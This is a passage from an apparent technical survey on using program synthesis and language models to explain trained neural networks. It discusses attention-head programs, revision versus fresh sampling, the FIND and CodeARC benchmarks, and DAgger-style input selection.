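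The rule will match about 198 of the 200 strings. If the loop sends back the two exceptions, the model can easily "fix" the program by adding a line that lists them and reverses the answer. The patched program matches all 200 strings in the prompt, but its agreement with the network on the 2,047 strings rises only from 2,027 to 2,029. Step 6 guards against this because the patched strings appeared in a prompt and so can't be among the held-out strings. The two programs therefore get the same held-out score, and the tie should go to the shorter one.

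As with random testing, the final figure for agreement needs fresh inputs that played no part in the search.

### What the language model contributes

Python can express far more than the example DSL. A Python program can use the order of the letters as well as their counts. And if the exceptions are the strings with three a's and three b's, a perfect program fits on one line:

`s.count("a") % 2 == 0 or s.count("a") == s.count("b") == 3`

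Even with types and a library function for even numbers, enumeration needed about 37 hours to search programs of the required length. A language model could write this line in one attempt, because it is ordinary Python. The model would still have to identify that both exceptions in the prompt contain three of each letter.

Language models learn from code that people wrote, so they tend to produce familiar operations, common library functions and readable names. HySynth kept only part of this knowledge, as probabilities for a grammar, while a model that writes whole programs can use all of it.

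This tendency helps if the network follows a rule that a programmer might have written, but it can mislead if the network does something unusual. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) provides some evidence of how strong the tendency is. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked what they had learned, with no program search involved. Three of the networks were language models trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, and Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. In an experiment with networks that draw circles, squares or triangles, it answered "handwritten digits" in 11 of 21 runs. Claude did use the weights to some extent, since it recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, but it fell back on a common answer where the evidence was hard to read.

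In a program search, scoring exposes a wrong guess of this kind. That only helps if the model then proposes something less familiar.

### What it can't guarantee

*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) points out that classical program synthesis aims for programs that are correct by construction. A language model does not guarantee correctness, so the study pairs it with a separate verifier and lets it retry when a program fails verification.

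Sampling also doesn't guarantee coverage. An enumeration that finishes size 4 without a match has ruled out every program of up to four symbols. A thousand failed samples from a language model may rule out only a few programs, because the model may have written the same ones hundreds of times. Even if the model finds a match, it may have missed a much smaller one.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model misses when it edits programs to reproduce wrong answers to ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The researchers gave the model a correct program for the puzzle and one wrong answer, and asked for a small set of line changes that would make the program produce that answer. They ran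 every edited program and kept only those that reproduced the wrong answer exactly.

For comparison, they also tried every possible single-line change, more than 16 million in all, on answers that people had given. With 15 samples per answer, the language model found 89% of the matching programs that the exhaustive search found. It missed the rest even though each was a single line away from a program in its prompt. The exhaustive search accounted for only 25.8% of the wrong answers, about half as many as the language model, because many answers need changes to several lines and the number of combinations grows too fast to try them all.

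### Writing programs for attention heads

The largest use of the loop on trained networks is the study by Hayes and colleagues, which covered all 1,664 attention heads in four language models. To set how much weight each token gets, an attention head converts the network's internal representation of every token into two lists of numbers, a query and a key. To find how much token i should draw from token j, it multiplies i's query by j's key, number by number, and adds up the results. For all tokens at once, this gives the table of weights

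A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),

where Q and K hold the queries and keys, and d is the length of each list. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then collects information from the tokens in those proportions.

The programs reproduce only the table A, and must do so from the text, without the queries and keys. BERT's heads can attend to tokens in both directions, while those of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. BERT and GPT-2 have 144 heads each, TinyLlama has 704 and Llama-3B has 672.

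Hayes and colleagues recorded the attention weights while the models processed TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. A full table has an entry for every pair of tokens, so they kept only the largest 2.5% of the weights. The prompt listed these by token pair, sorted into bands from high to low. For one GPT-2 head, the list includes a weight of 1.000 from "He" to itself and 0.014 from "said" to "me". A typical prompt was about 4,000 tokens long.

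The prompt also suggested looking for positional patterns (such as attention to the previous or first token), grammatical patterns, and mixtures of the two. It came with helper functions and software that labels the grammar of a sentence. The language model could write any Python code, but these hints probably narrowed the search much as a DSL would.

The language model revised each head's program once. The researchers found the sentences on which the program had the highest and lowest IoU, gave the model the real and predicted weights side by side, and asked for a new version. They kept whichever version scored better on held-out sentences. They didn't report how often the revised version scored better, so we can't tell from the study whether the revision was worthwhile.

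That cost was low in any case, since the totals given earlier come to about four cents and 9,000 input tokens per candidate. According to the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the programs, though an appendix also lists GPT-4o.

### Borrowing a program from another head

After writing a program for each head, Hayes and colleagues tested every program on the other heads of the same model too. The best program for a head was nearly always one that the language model had written for a different head:

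| Model | Heads whose best program came from another head | Mean IoU with own program | Mean IoU with best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.8% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama | 99.9% | 0.28 | 0.67 |

By these percentages, only six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama did best with their own program. Some of this is expected, because if a hundred heads follow almost the same pattern, their programs will nearly tie on each head, and a head's own program is unlikely to score highest. But near-ties can't explain a rise in mean IoU from 0.28 to 0.67. With a TinyLlama head's own data in the prompt, the language model usually wrote a program much worse than one already in the collection.

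The examples in the prompt therefore seem to have served more to produce many varied programs than to specify what each should do. Matching programs to heads required only ordinary computation, with no further calls to the language model. For TinyLlama, this means testing 704 programs on each of 704 heads, or about 496,000 combinations. The programs form a kind of library, but unlike DreamCoder's, it consists of whole programs and doesn't help to write new ones.

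Choosing the best of several hundred programs also makes it more likely that the top score is partly due to chance. The paper evaluates the programs on held-out stories but doesn't describe choosing a program on one set of stories and scoring it on another. The reported values may therefore be slightly too high.

### How closely the programs match

The paper gives several figures for the best programs, and they don't agree:

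| Model | Mean IoU in the main text | Mean IoU in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3B | 0.79 | not given |

The abstract reports a median "as high as 70%", which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 0.79 for Llama-3B. If half of that model's heads scored 0.70 or less, the other half would have to average at least 0.88. The appendix also describes Llama-3B's matches as moderate and weaker than GPT-2's, although the main text gives Llama-3B the higher mean.

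The programs seem to reach a mean IoU of 0.6 to 0.7 on GPT-2 and somewhat more on TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues also conclude that heads in larger models are easier to describe. Both sets of figures put TinyLlama above GPT-2, but the evidence for Llama-3B depends on the 0.79 figure. BERT had the poorest matches, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to its bidirectional attention.

In every model, the best programs beat simple baselines, such as spreading attention evenly or putting it all on a random token. Many of the good programs are also simple. In GPT-2's early layers, most of the best programs put nearly all the attention on the first token, while programs based on grammar are more common in the middle layers. A substantial share of heads stayed below an IoU of 0.6, so we don't have a good description of those heads.

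### Replacing a head and deleting it

Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in the running models with programs, in descending order of IoU. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct next tokens. In the most favourable case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16%, which means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 14%.

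This figure means little unless compared with the damage from deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads did more damage than replacing them with programs at every level tested, so the programs preserved something the models use. In TinyLlama, replacement did less damage than deletion only after about a quarter of the heads, or roughly 176, had been replaced or deleted.

Hayes and colleagues think that most of the first heads replaced were attention sinks. Such heads put most of their weight on one token, usually the first, regardless of the text. In a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, later text can't affect the first token's representation, so a head that draws almost entirely on that token adds very little information about the rest of the text, and the model can work without it. Such a head is also very easy to imitate, because a one-line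 program that always picks the first token gets a high IoU. Replacing the heads with the highest IoU first therefore favours heads that are easy to explain and that the model doesn't much need.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't include the best test of it, a control that gives every head the first-token program in the same order. If that did as little damage as the chosen programs, the details of those programs would not affect the model.

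Another control gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a first-token head. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. Forcing a head to draw on the wrong tokens is evidently much worse than removing it, so this comparison makes the chosen programs look better than a comparison with deletion would. The categories also overlapped, and none of the three models met the limit the researchers had set on how similar the average patterns of different categories could be.

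They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Replacing 30–40% of the heads didn't significantly reduce the scores, so they conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. The results don't support so strong a conclusion, because deleting heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them, up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Each test also had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and a small loss would be hard to detect.

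Even a perfect replacement would explain only part of a head, because the program determines only where the head gets its information. The head's trained weights still control what it takes from there and passes on.

### Writing programs for a model's answers

The same loop can work on a model's answers without using its internals. LeGris and colleagues studied the mistakes of people and of two open-weight reasoning models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B. They collected ten answers from each model for each of 400 ARC puzzles, with GPT-OSS-120B running at three levels of reasoning effort.

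| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers that a program reproduced | How much shorter the programs were than controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% |

The last column needs a control because the method favours short programs. It replaces lines and then removes any code that no longer affects the result, so a program can shrink but never grow. The researchers therefore ran the same procedure on correct answers and compared program lengths on puzzles that people and all the model settings sometimes got wrong. The programs for wrong answers were still shorter than those for correct ones, especially for the weaker settings. This suggests the models often apply a simplified version of the right rule.

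These programs may not explain the models, because each one reproduces only a single answer to a single input and was derived from a program that already solves the puzzle. One could test whether the model follows the simplified rule by changing the puzzle's input grid, using the program to predict the new wrong answer, and asking the model again, but the study didn't do this.

In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, an unreviewed course project from Stanford University, Tey and Jiang tested programs on new inputs, but only for two small behaviours. For one, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy a house, given its cost, size and distance from a school, and had a small code model write a program from 100 of the answers. The program recommends a house if it costs less than 150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 units from the school. Its answers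 matched Gemini's on 87% of held-out cases.

We can't tell how good 87% is without knowing how often Gemini answered "no". If Gemini rejected 80% of the houses, a program that always returns "no" would score 80%. The condition on distance is also strange, because it rules out the houses closest to a school. It could be a real quirk of Gemini or an accident of the 100 examples. When Gemini had to pick its favourite of two numbers, a program that always returns the second one agreed with it 72% of the time.

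Language models also write control programs directly from a task description. In *CAMEL* (2025), a model wrote Python controllers for simulated robots, and human experts watched videos to choose the best. The controllers had no trained network to match, so they are evidence about the task rather than about any network.

### Revising a program or starting again

Each revision uses an attempt that could have gone to a new program, so a fair test compares revision with generating the same number of new programs. Tey and Jiang's main experiment shows the problem with unequal numbers of attempts. On 11 hidden functions in ordinary code, training raised a small model's average score from 0.64 to 0.91. But training sampled eight programs per target at each of 100 steps, and their table reports the best step, so some of the gain may come from hundreds of extra attempts.

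Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a preprint by a single researcher, controls for this. Three small code models attempted 378 short Python tasks and got up to eight retries on those they failed. In one condition, the retry used the original prompt again, with no mention of the failure. In the others, the prompt also contained the failed program, followed by a bare notice that it was wrong, by the details of a failed test, or by those details and an instruction to diagnose the fault first. The shares of tasks solved were:

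| Model size | First attempt only | Original prompt again | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test | Failed program, test and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, revising with test results scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt but 6.1 points lower than starting again. Adding test results to the bare notice gave no measurable improvement at any model size. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model with its old program in the prompt tends to repeat it. Between 33% and 68% of such retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% when the model started afresh.

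The loss was smaller for models with better first attempts, and at 7 billion parameters the differences were no longer significant. A second family of models showed the same trend. This makes sense if anchoring does more harm when the first program is worse. The result may therefore not carry over to today's much stronger models.

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, another single-author preprint, tested somewhat larger models on 164 Python problems, with five attempts at each. With Llama 3.1 8B, fresh draws solved 79.9% of the problems and revision solved 76.8%. Revision did better by 2.4 percentage points with Llama 3.3 70B, where it also used less than half as many tokens, and by 3.6 points with Llama 4 Scout. The two methods tied with Qwen3 32B. However, a gap of 2.4 points is only four problems. The fresh draws were also sampled more randomly than the revisions, so the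 comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback.

Revision also fixes some types of error more often than others. Across all the models in that study, it fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, but only about 45% of cases where a program ran normally and gave a wrong output. A candidate program that disagrees with a network usually fails in the second way. By contrast, *CRUST-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for translating C code into safe Rust, used feedback from a compiler, which points to specific faults. In a pilot with ten tasks and six model calls per task, revising one program up to five times beat drawing three programs and revising each once.

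The clearest gain from revision comes from ARC puzzles. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, compared 6,000 fresh programs per puzzle with 3,000 fresh programs followed by 3,000 revisions:

| Model | Puzzles solved with fresh programs only | Puzzles solved with revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 14B | 12.6% | 19.9% |
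| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 12.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 18.5% | 25.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 19.8% | 26.3% |

Two differences may explain why revision did so much better here than in Verma's experiment. First, the search chose from thousands of programs and mostly revised ones that already got some of the examples right, so the models were anchored to better code. Second, an ARC puzzle is specified only by its examples, so a list of the ones a program gets wrong is useful information. Explaining a network is similar in both respects. The comparison counts attempts, but a revision prompt is longer because it contains a program and its outputs, so the advantage per token is smaller than the one shown in the table.

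Models can also get better at revising. When Pourcel and colleagues trained the 14B model on its own successful revisions and used it for the second half of the search, the share of training puzzles solved rose from 34.8% to 42.9%.

More elaborate loops keep a population of programs and use rules to decide which ones to revise. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested one such system, ShinkaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent draws matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and a simple method that put randomly selected earlier working programs into the prompt matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so these counts could easily change if the tests were repeated.

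The researchers' input to the search made a bigger difference. ShinkaEvolve found a known result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, a better formulation improved every method's result by more than any search had managed with the old one. For a search on a network, the corresponding choices are which behaviour to show in the prompt and which helper functions to provide.

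None of these comparisons used a trained network as the target, and none tested the option closest to CEGIS, which is to add the counterexamples to the prompt but leave out the failed program. In the invented example, a model shown the even-number rule may just add special cases for the two exceptions. It might be more likely to find what the two strings have in common if it started fresh with them among its examples.

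## Benchmarks of opaque functions

If a search returns a program that agrees with a trained network on 80% of inputs, either the search missed a better program or none exists. We usually can't tell which. Researchers therefore also test search methods on functions whose rule they know but hide from the method. The method can run the function on inputs but can't see its code, and the researchers compare the program it returns with the real rule. Since a correct program exists, a failure means the method missed it.

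Two benchmarks of opaque functions, FIND (2023) and CodeARC (2025), have mainly tested language models that choose their own inputs and then write code.

### The functions in FIND

FIND contains 2,275 functions, of which 1,000 take numbers and 1,000 take strings. Nearly all of these are ordinary code.

The numeric functions include straight lines, sine waves and square roots, and 15% of them add or multiply two simpler functions. Others have added noise, an overwritten part of the range, or a small trained network in place of the formula. Schwettmann and colleagues overwrote that part of the range with a nearly constant value, the function's average. Each trained network has two layers and learned its formula from 10,000 points between −100 and 100. Scoring covers −128 to 128, so more than a fifth of the scored range lies outside the training range, and there the network's outputs may have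 little to do with the formula.

Among the string functions, 30% apply one operation, such as reversing the string, and 70% chain two. One of the chained functions reverses a string and then replaces each "a" with "b", turning "apple" into "elppb".

The other 275 functions run on Vicuna-13B, a language model given a written instruction for each function. In 200 of them, Vicuna rates how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, or to either of two concepts. For the concept "road transport", "bus" gets 0.98 and "cat" gets 0.0006. The remaining 75 look up facts, such as the capital of a country. They cover 25 relations, each in a plain version and two versions with an exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in Asia.

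Vicuna, a trained network, produces the outputs of these 275 functions, but it follows an instruction that a person wrote, so a short description of each function exists from the start. Vicuna gave the right fact 91.2% of the time, so even a perfect description of a relation would not match its output on about one input in eleven.

### How FIND scores an answer

FIND scores code with the tests from the first section: a normalised error below 0.1 for numbers, and exact matches on ten inputs for strings.

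FIND also scores descriptions written in ordinary language. A second language model, the judge, is given the description and three input-output pairs, one from the hidden function and two from different functions of the same type. The judge picks the pair that fits the description best, and it does this ten times per function. For the concept functions, it is given only words and picks the one that belongs to the concept. Random guessing would score 0.33.

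The judge is a version of Vicuna that Schwettmann and colleagues trained for this task. When they gave it the true descriptions, it picked correctly 96% of the time for strings and at least 98% for concepts and relations. Its scores for individual functions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of human judges.

### Results on FIND

In the main experiment, a language model ran each function on inputs it chose, looked at the outputs, and continued until it was ready to answer. For concepts and relations, the team also tried supplying ten example inputs, either as the only evidence or as a starting point for further queries. The scores were:

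| Functions | Answer | Evidence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | code | own queries | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Strings | code | own queries | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Strings | description | own queries | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Concepts | description | own queries | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Concepts | description | supplied examples | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Concepts | description | both | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Relations | description | own queries | 0.37 | 0.78 |
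| Relations | description | supplied examples | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Relations | description | both | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Two Llama 2 models did much worse. When they chose their own queries, they recovered almost no code, and their string descriptions scored no better than guessing. They often made up the function's outputs without running it.

Of GPT-4's two scores on string functions, 0.23 for code and 0.82 for descriptions, the code score is the relevant one for program search. Code has to reproduce the function's output, while a description only has to help a judge recognize it. Suppose a function reverses a string and replaces "a" with "b". The incomplete description "reverses the string" is enough for the judge to prefer "apple → elppb" to "apple → APPLE", but code that only reverses the string fails on every test input that contains an "a". Guessing alone also gives a description score of 0.33.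 If the judge guesses whenever a description is useless, a score of 0.82 means that about 73% of the descriptions were useful.

The numeric test is more lenient than the string test. In one example, the function's value drops from 9.7 to 0.7 at around x = 5.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7. It then wrote a program that puts the drop between −6 and 0, which contradicts those results. The program still passes because it is accurate over most of the range, which keeps its error under the benchmark's formula to about 0.04.

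### Why the agents missed exceptions

GPT-4 missed the exception in almost all of the relation functions that had one, although the prompt warned that there might be one. Schwettmann and colleagues think it tried too few inputs. An agent that has seen the right capitals for France, Japan and Egypt has little reason to suspect that the function returns the wrong one for Peru.

The scoring barely penalised descriptions that left out the exception. Only two of the ten tests used the exceptional part of the domain, and a description can pass those without mentioning the exception. If the choices are "Peru → undefined", "ruby → red" and a third unrelated pair, the description "maps countries to capitals" still fits the first best. Descriptions of functions with exceptions even scored slightly higher than descriptions of plain ones.

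Exceptions in numeric functions can be equally easy to miss, because some cover a stretch only 5 units long. Twenty random points between −128 and 128 hit such a stretch about a third of the time, while 52 points spaced 5 apart always hit it. GPT-4 tested 101 points in a single call in the example above, so it could have run this sweep on any function. If an agent misses the stretch, its program may still pass, like the program |x| in the first section.

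An agent could therefore do well on FIND and still miss nearly all of a trained network's exceptions, such as "25.net".

### Why supplied examples helped

For the concept functions, GPT-4 tended to begin with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". This worked for "road transport", because "car" immediately got a high value. It doesn't work for "arachnids" or "the New York Times", where almost every common word gets a value near zero and the agent learns very little from each query.

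Each supplied set had two words related to the concept and eight unrelated ones. Two high values among ten words are often enough to identify the concept, so the examples raised GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 0.89. GPT-4 also scored 0.89 with the ten examples alone, so its own queries added nothing. On relations, the examples alone did slightly worse than GPT-4's own queries, and combining the two raised the score to 0.92.

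However, people who knew the concept wrote these examples. Someone studying a real neuron has no such examples and would first have to run the network on a large dataset to find inputs that activate the neuron strongly. The 0.89 therefore measures GPT-4's ability to interpret good evidence but not to find it.

All these models are now several generations old. Researchers still cite FIND, for example in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), but searches found no FIND scores for newer models.

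### How CodeARC works

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) imitates reverse engineering, where someone has a working program without its source code and tries to write an equivalent one. It uses 1,114 Python functions from three public sets of coding problems. The functions have between 2 and 74 lines of code, with an average of 9.5 in the largest set.

A language model works on each function as follows:

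1. It receives ten inputs with the hidden function's outputs.
2. It can ask for the outputs on further inputs of its choice, up to 30 input-output pairs in total, including the first ten.
3. When it submits a program, two differential-testing tools look for a counterexample.
4. If the tools find one, the model sees it and can ask for more outputs or revise its program.
5. It gets two such checks, and it succeeds if a program passes.

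This is the counterexample loop from earlier, with a language model in place of the enumeration and the testing tools as an imperfect checker.

Wei and colleagues describe one case in full. In the ten starting examples, the hidden function returned "true" for lists like [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and "false" for lists like [1, 2, 2, 4, 5]. The model queried the function on ten more lists, including one with both 1 and 1.0, which the function treated as a repetition. The model inferred that the function checks whether all elements are different, and it wrote a program that compares every pair and fits all 20 examples.

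The testing tools then tried [1, 2, 3, 4, [5, 6], [5, 6]], a list that contains other lists. The model's program returned "false", but the hidden function crashed. The model inferred that the function puts the elements into a Python set, which can't contain lists. It submitted a new program that compares the length of the list with the size of its set, and this program passed.

The first program already described the function's purpose correctly. It failed only because CodeARC also counts how a function crashes as part of its behaviour.

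### Scores on CodeARC

Wei and colleagues tested 18 models on two versions of the benchmark. In one, the model sees the function's original name, such as `is_palindrome`. In the other, every function is called `solution`. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| o1-mini | 53.2% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 41.3% |
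| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.3% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 4.8% |

The top three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They also needed fewer input-output pairs. With names hidden, o3-mini used 16 on average, compared with 25 for GPT-4o. But QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, solved only 15.4%.

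Ten examples were often too few to identify the function. Across both versions, o3-mini's first program fit all ten starting examples in 67.6% of cases but passed the testing tools in 38.9%, so more than four in ten of the programs that fit every example were wrong. Success rates rose with larger budgets.

Searches found later scores only for small open models. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, ran the CodeARC procedure on six models with function names hidden and ten starting examples. Success rates ranged from 11.3% for Olmo 3 7B to 29.9% for Qwen2.5 32B. A method that chooses queries by their expected information, explained in the next section, reached 18% to 42%.

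These rates aren't fully comparable with the 2025 ones, because Chan and Cotterell used only one of the two testing tools. Two of the three models that appear in both papers scored within about half a percentage point of their earlier result, but Llama 3.2 3B scored 12.5%, up from 4.8%.

These results don't measure today's strongest models, which are much better at writing code than o3-mini and could probably score well above 52.7%.

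*Trace2ST* (2026) used a language model to reconstruct industrial control programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs. After at most three checks, 43 of 47 reconstructions reproduced the recording exactly, and average agreement on new recordings was 0.94. These were also ordinary programs, and average agreement is a more lenient measure than CodeARC's, where a single counterexample means failure.

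In an earlier trial in the same paper, one controller contained a timer, and the recording showed only a lower bound on its duration. The model's program used 1 second, but the real value was 1.5. The program matched the recording perfectly but agreed with new recordings only 70% of the time. A better model couldn't have avoided this error, because the recording didn't contain the exact duration, but an extra query might have revealed it.

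Scores also depend on which functions the designers choose. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) sorts its hidden systems into easy and hard. In one set of results, o4-mini averaged 0.64 on 11 easy systems and 0.15 on nine hard ones, and four Qwen models scored zero on every hard one. A single success rate such as 52.7% is therefore mostly useful for comparing models on the same functions.

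### Whether the models have seen the answers

CodeARC's functions come from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, three sets of coding problems public since 2021. The models in the table came out years later, so their training data probably included many of these functions. A model may then recognise a function from its examples and recall the code, which is much easier than working out an unfamiliar rule.

Wei and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by leaving out the written problem descriptions, which could trigger a memorised answer. Hiding the names, which removes another cue, lowered every model's score. But this drop doesn't measure memorisation, because a name like `is_palindrome` would also help a programmer who had never seen the benchmark.

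Hiding the names doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a model can recognise a familiar exercise from the examples. In the solved case above, the final program is the standard Python way to check a list for repetitions. The model may have deduced it from the crash or remembered it, and the record of its queries doesn't show which.

o3-mini clearly didn't recall every function, since it still failed on 47% of them with names hidden. More than 80% of the functions come from APPS, the source of the harder, competition-style problems, so a model may have seen many of them and still be unable to reproduce them.

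A stronger test would use functions written after a model's training ended. Another would use a well-known function with a small change, such as a repetition check that returns the opposite answer for lists of length 7. A model that relies on memory would probably keep proposing the original. Wei and colleagues report neither test. Memorization is less of a problem for FIND because it generates its functions with random settings, such as the exact point where a value drops, although the types of function are familiar.

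Memorisation matters here because it wouldn't help with most trained networks. If a network has learned an odd rule, no public code contains it. Familiarity could even do harm, as in Kundu's experiments, where Claude fell back on common answers. Chan and Cotterell found something similar on CodeARC when they grouped each model's proposed programs by behaviour. The most probable group was correct much less often than its share of the probability.

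### What the scores say about trained networks

Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for explaining real models. This seems right for the simpler functions, because an agent that can't work out that a function reverses a string and replaces a letter is unlikely to succeed with a network that has learned the same rule plus some mistakes.

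A model can fail CodeARC with a program that would be a good explanation. Suppose a model proposes the even-number rule for the invented network, and the rule agrees with the network on 99.0% of strings. FIND's ten test strings would usually miss the exceptions, so the rule would probably pass. CodeARC's tools would reject the rule as soon as they found one exception. If the model then added that string as a special case, the second check could find another exception, and the model would fail. Neither benchmark would report the 99.0% agreement, which someone studying the network needs to know.

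A high score on CodeARC wouldn't carry over directly to trained networks either. Every function in CodeARC has an exact program, usually a short one, that a person wrote for a purpose. A trained network may have no such program, and a method that always looks for one can waste its budget on exceptions, as L* did. CodeARC doesn't test whether a method stops at the right point and reports an approximate rule.

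The inputs also differ in how many features could matter. A short list or string has few, and a model can often guess which ones to vary, while an image or a long text has many more. FIND also treats every function as a black box, while most research on explaining networks looks inside them, as Schwettmann and colleagues point out.

These gaps could be closed by a benchmark that hides trained networks and scores programs by how well they match. Nobody seems to have published one so far, though several projects come close:

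- FIND's small trained networks are real targets of this kind, but they make up only 15% of the numeric functions and each one imitates a simple formula.
- *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) has agents study features inside trained networks. It scores them on measures such as how selectively a feature responds and whether it can steer the network, and it doesn't appear to ask for programs. Overall scores for four recent models ranged from 57 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 65 for Claude Opus 5.
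- Tracr, a compiler, turns short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct program exactly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to recover the full program from such weights. But these networks never went through training, so they lack the irregularities that make trained networks hard to explain.

The 54 recurrent networks of Weiss and colleagues may be the best existing model for such a benchmark. Each network learned a known language, so the researchers could compare the extracted automaton with the language as well as with the network. A benchmark would need both comparisons to distinguish a failed search from a faulty network.

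There also seems to be no comparison of enumeration, counterexample loops and language models under the same budget, on networks or on ordinary code. The comparison on game-playing agents used trained networks, but its methods had different kinds of limits, and none used a counterexample loop.

Pourcel and colleagues list the results of many methods on ARC puzzles, along with the number of attempts each one used. A search with a hand-written DSL solved 39.0% of the puzzles, and their own search with trained language models solved 52.0% with 30,000 attempts per puzzle. But they list the DSL search's number of attempts as unknown and mark the comparison as unfair, partly because that search had used the validation puzzles.

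## Choosing which inputs to ask the network about

Every search method compares its candidates with the network on some set of inputs, and it can't distinguish two candidates that give the same answers on that set. In the invented example, the even-number rule and the 17-symbol program differ only on the 20 strings with three a's and three b's. A search that draws strings at random needs about 102 draws on average to hit one of the 20. The search could instead run both programs on all 2,047 strings, which requires no runs of the network, and pick a string on which they differ. Running the network once on that string would then rule out one of the two.

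### Random inputs and training data

Random inputs are easy to generate but rarely include highly structured ones, such as the nested brackets that random testing missed in Weiss and colleagues' experiments.

Another common source of inputs is the network's training data. It resembles what the network will process in use, but it reveals few of the network's mistakes, because training has already removed most of them on that data. For example, a program for the intended rule would match the email network of Weiss and colleagues on every training string, so testing on those strings would not reveal that the network wrongly accepts "25.net". A search that uses only training data may therefore describe the task rather than the network.

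### Situations that the program brings about

For a network that controls something, such as a car or a game character, the obvious data is a recording of the network at work, but such recordings leave out the situations that the network avoids. Suppose a program copies a network's driving but steers slightly too little in bends. After a few seconds, the car is nearer the edge of the track than in any recorded example, so the program's next action may be much worse, and the car drifts further.

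Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a program picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average in a run of T steps. The bound contains T² because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and every step after it may also go wrong. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, a program given independent inputs would average 0.1 mistakes per run, but one whose actions affect its later inputs could average up to 100.

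Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. With a network as the expert, it works like this:

1. Record the network at work and fit a program to its actions.
2. Let the program take control and record the situations it gets into.
3. Run the network on each of those situations to find out what it would have done.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, fit a new program and return to step 2.
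5. After the last round, keep the program that does best in validation runs.

Each new program therefore learns from situations that earlier programs drifted into. Ross and colleagues prove that the number of disagreements with the expert then grows only in proportion to T, to at most about Tε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best available program on all the collected situations. The proof requires enough rounds and a strongly convex loss function, which has a single minimum. Searches over programs usually lack such a function, so for them DAgger is a sensible heuristic without the guarantee.

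Lost reward is harder to limit than disagreement, because one wrong action can lose all the later reward. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, querying the expert during learning can't improve on plain imitation.

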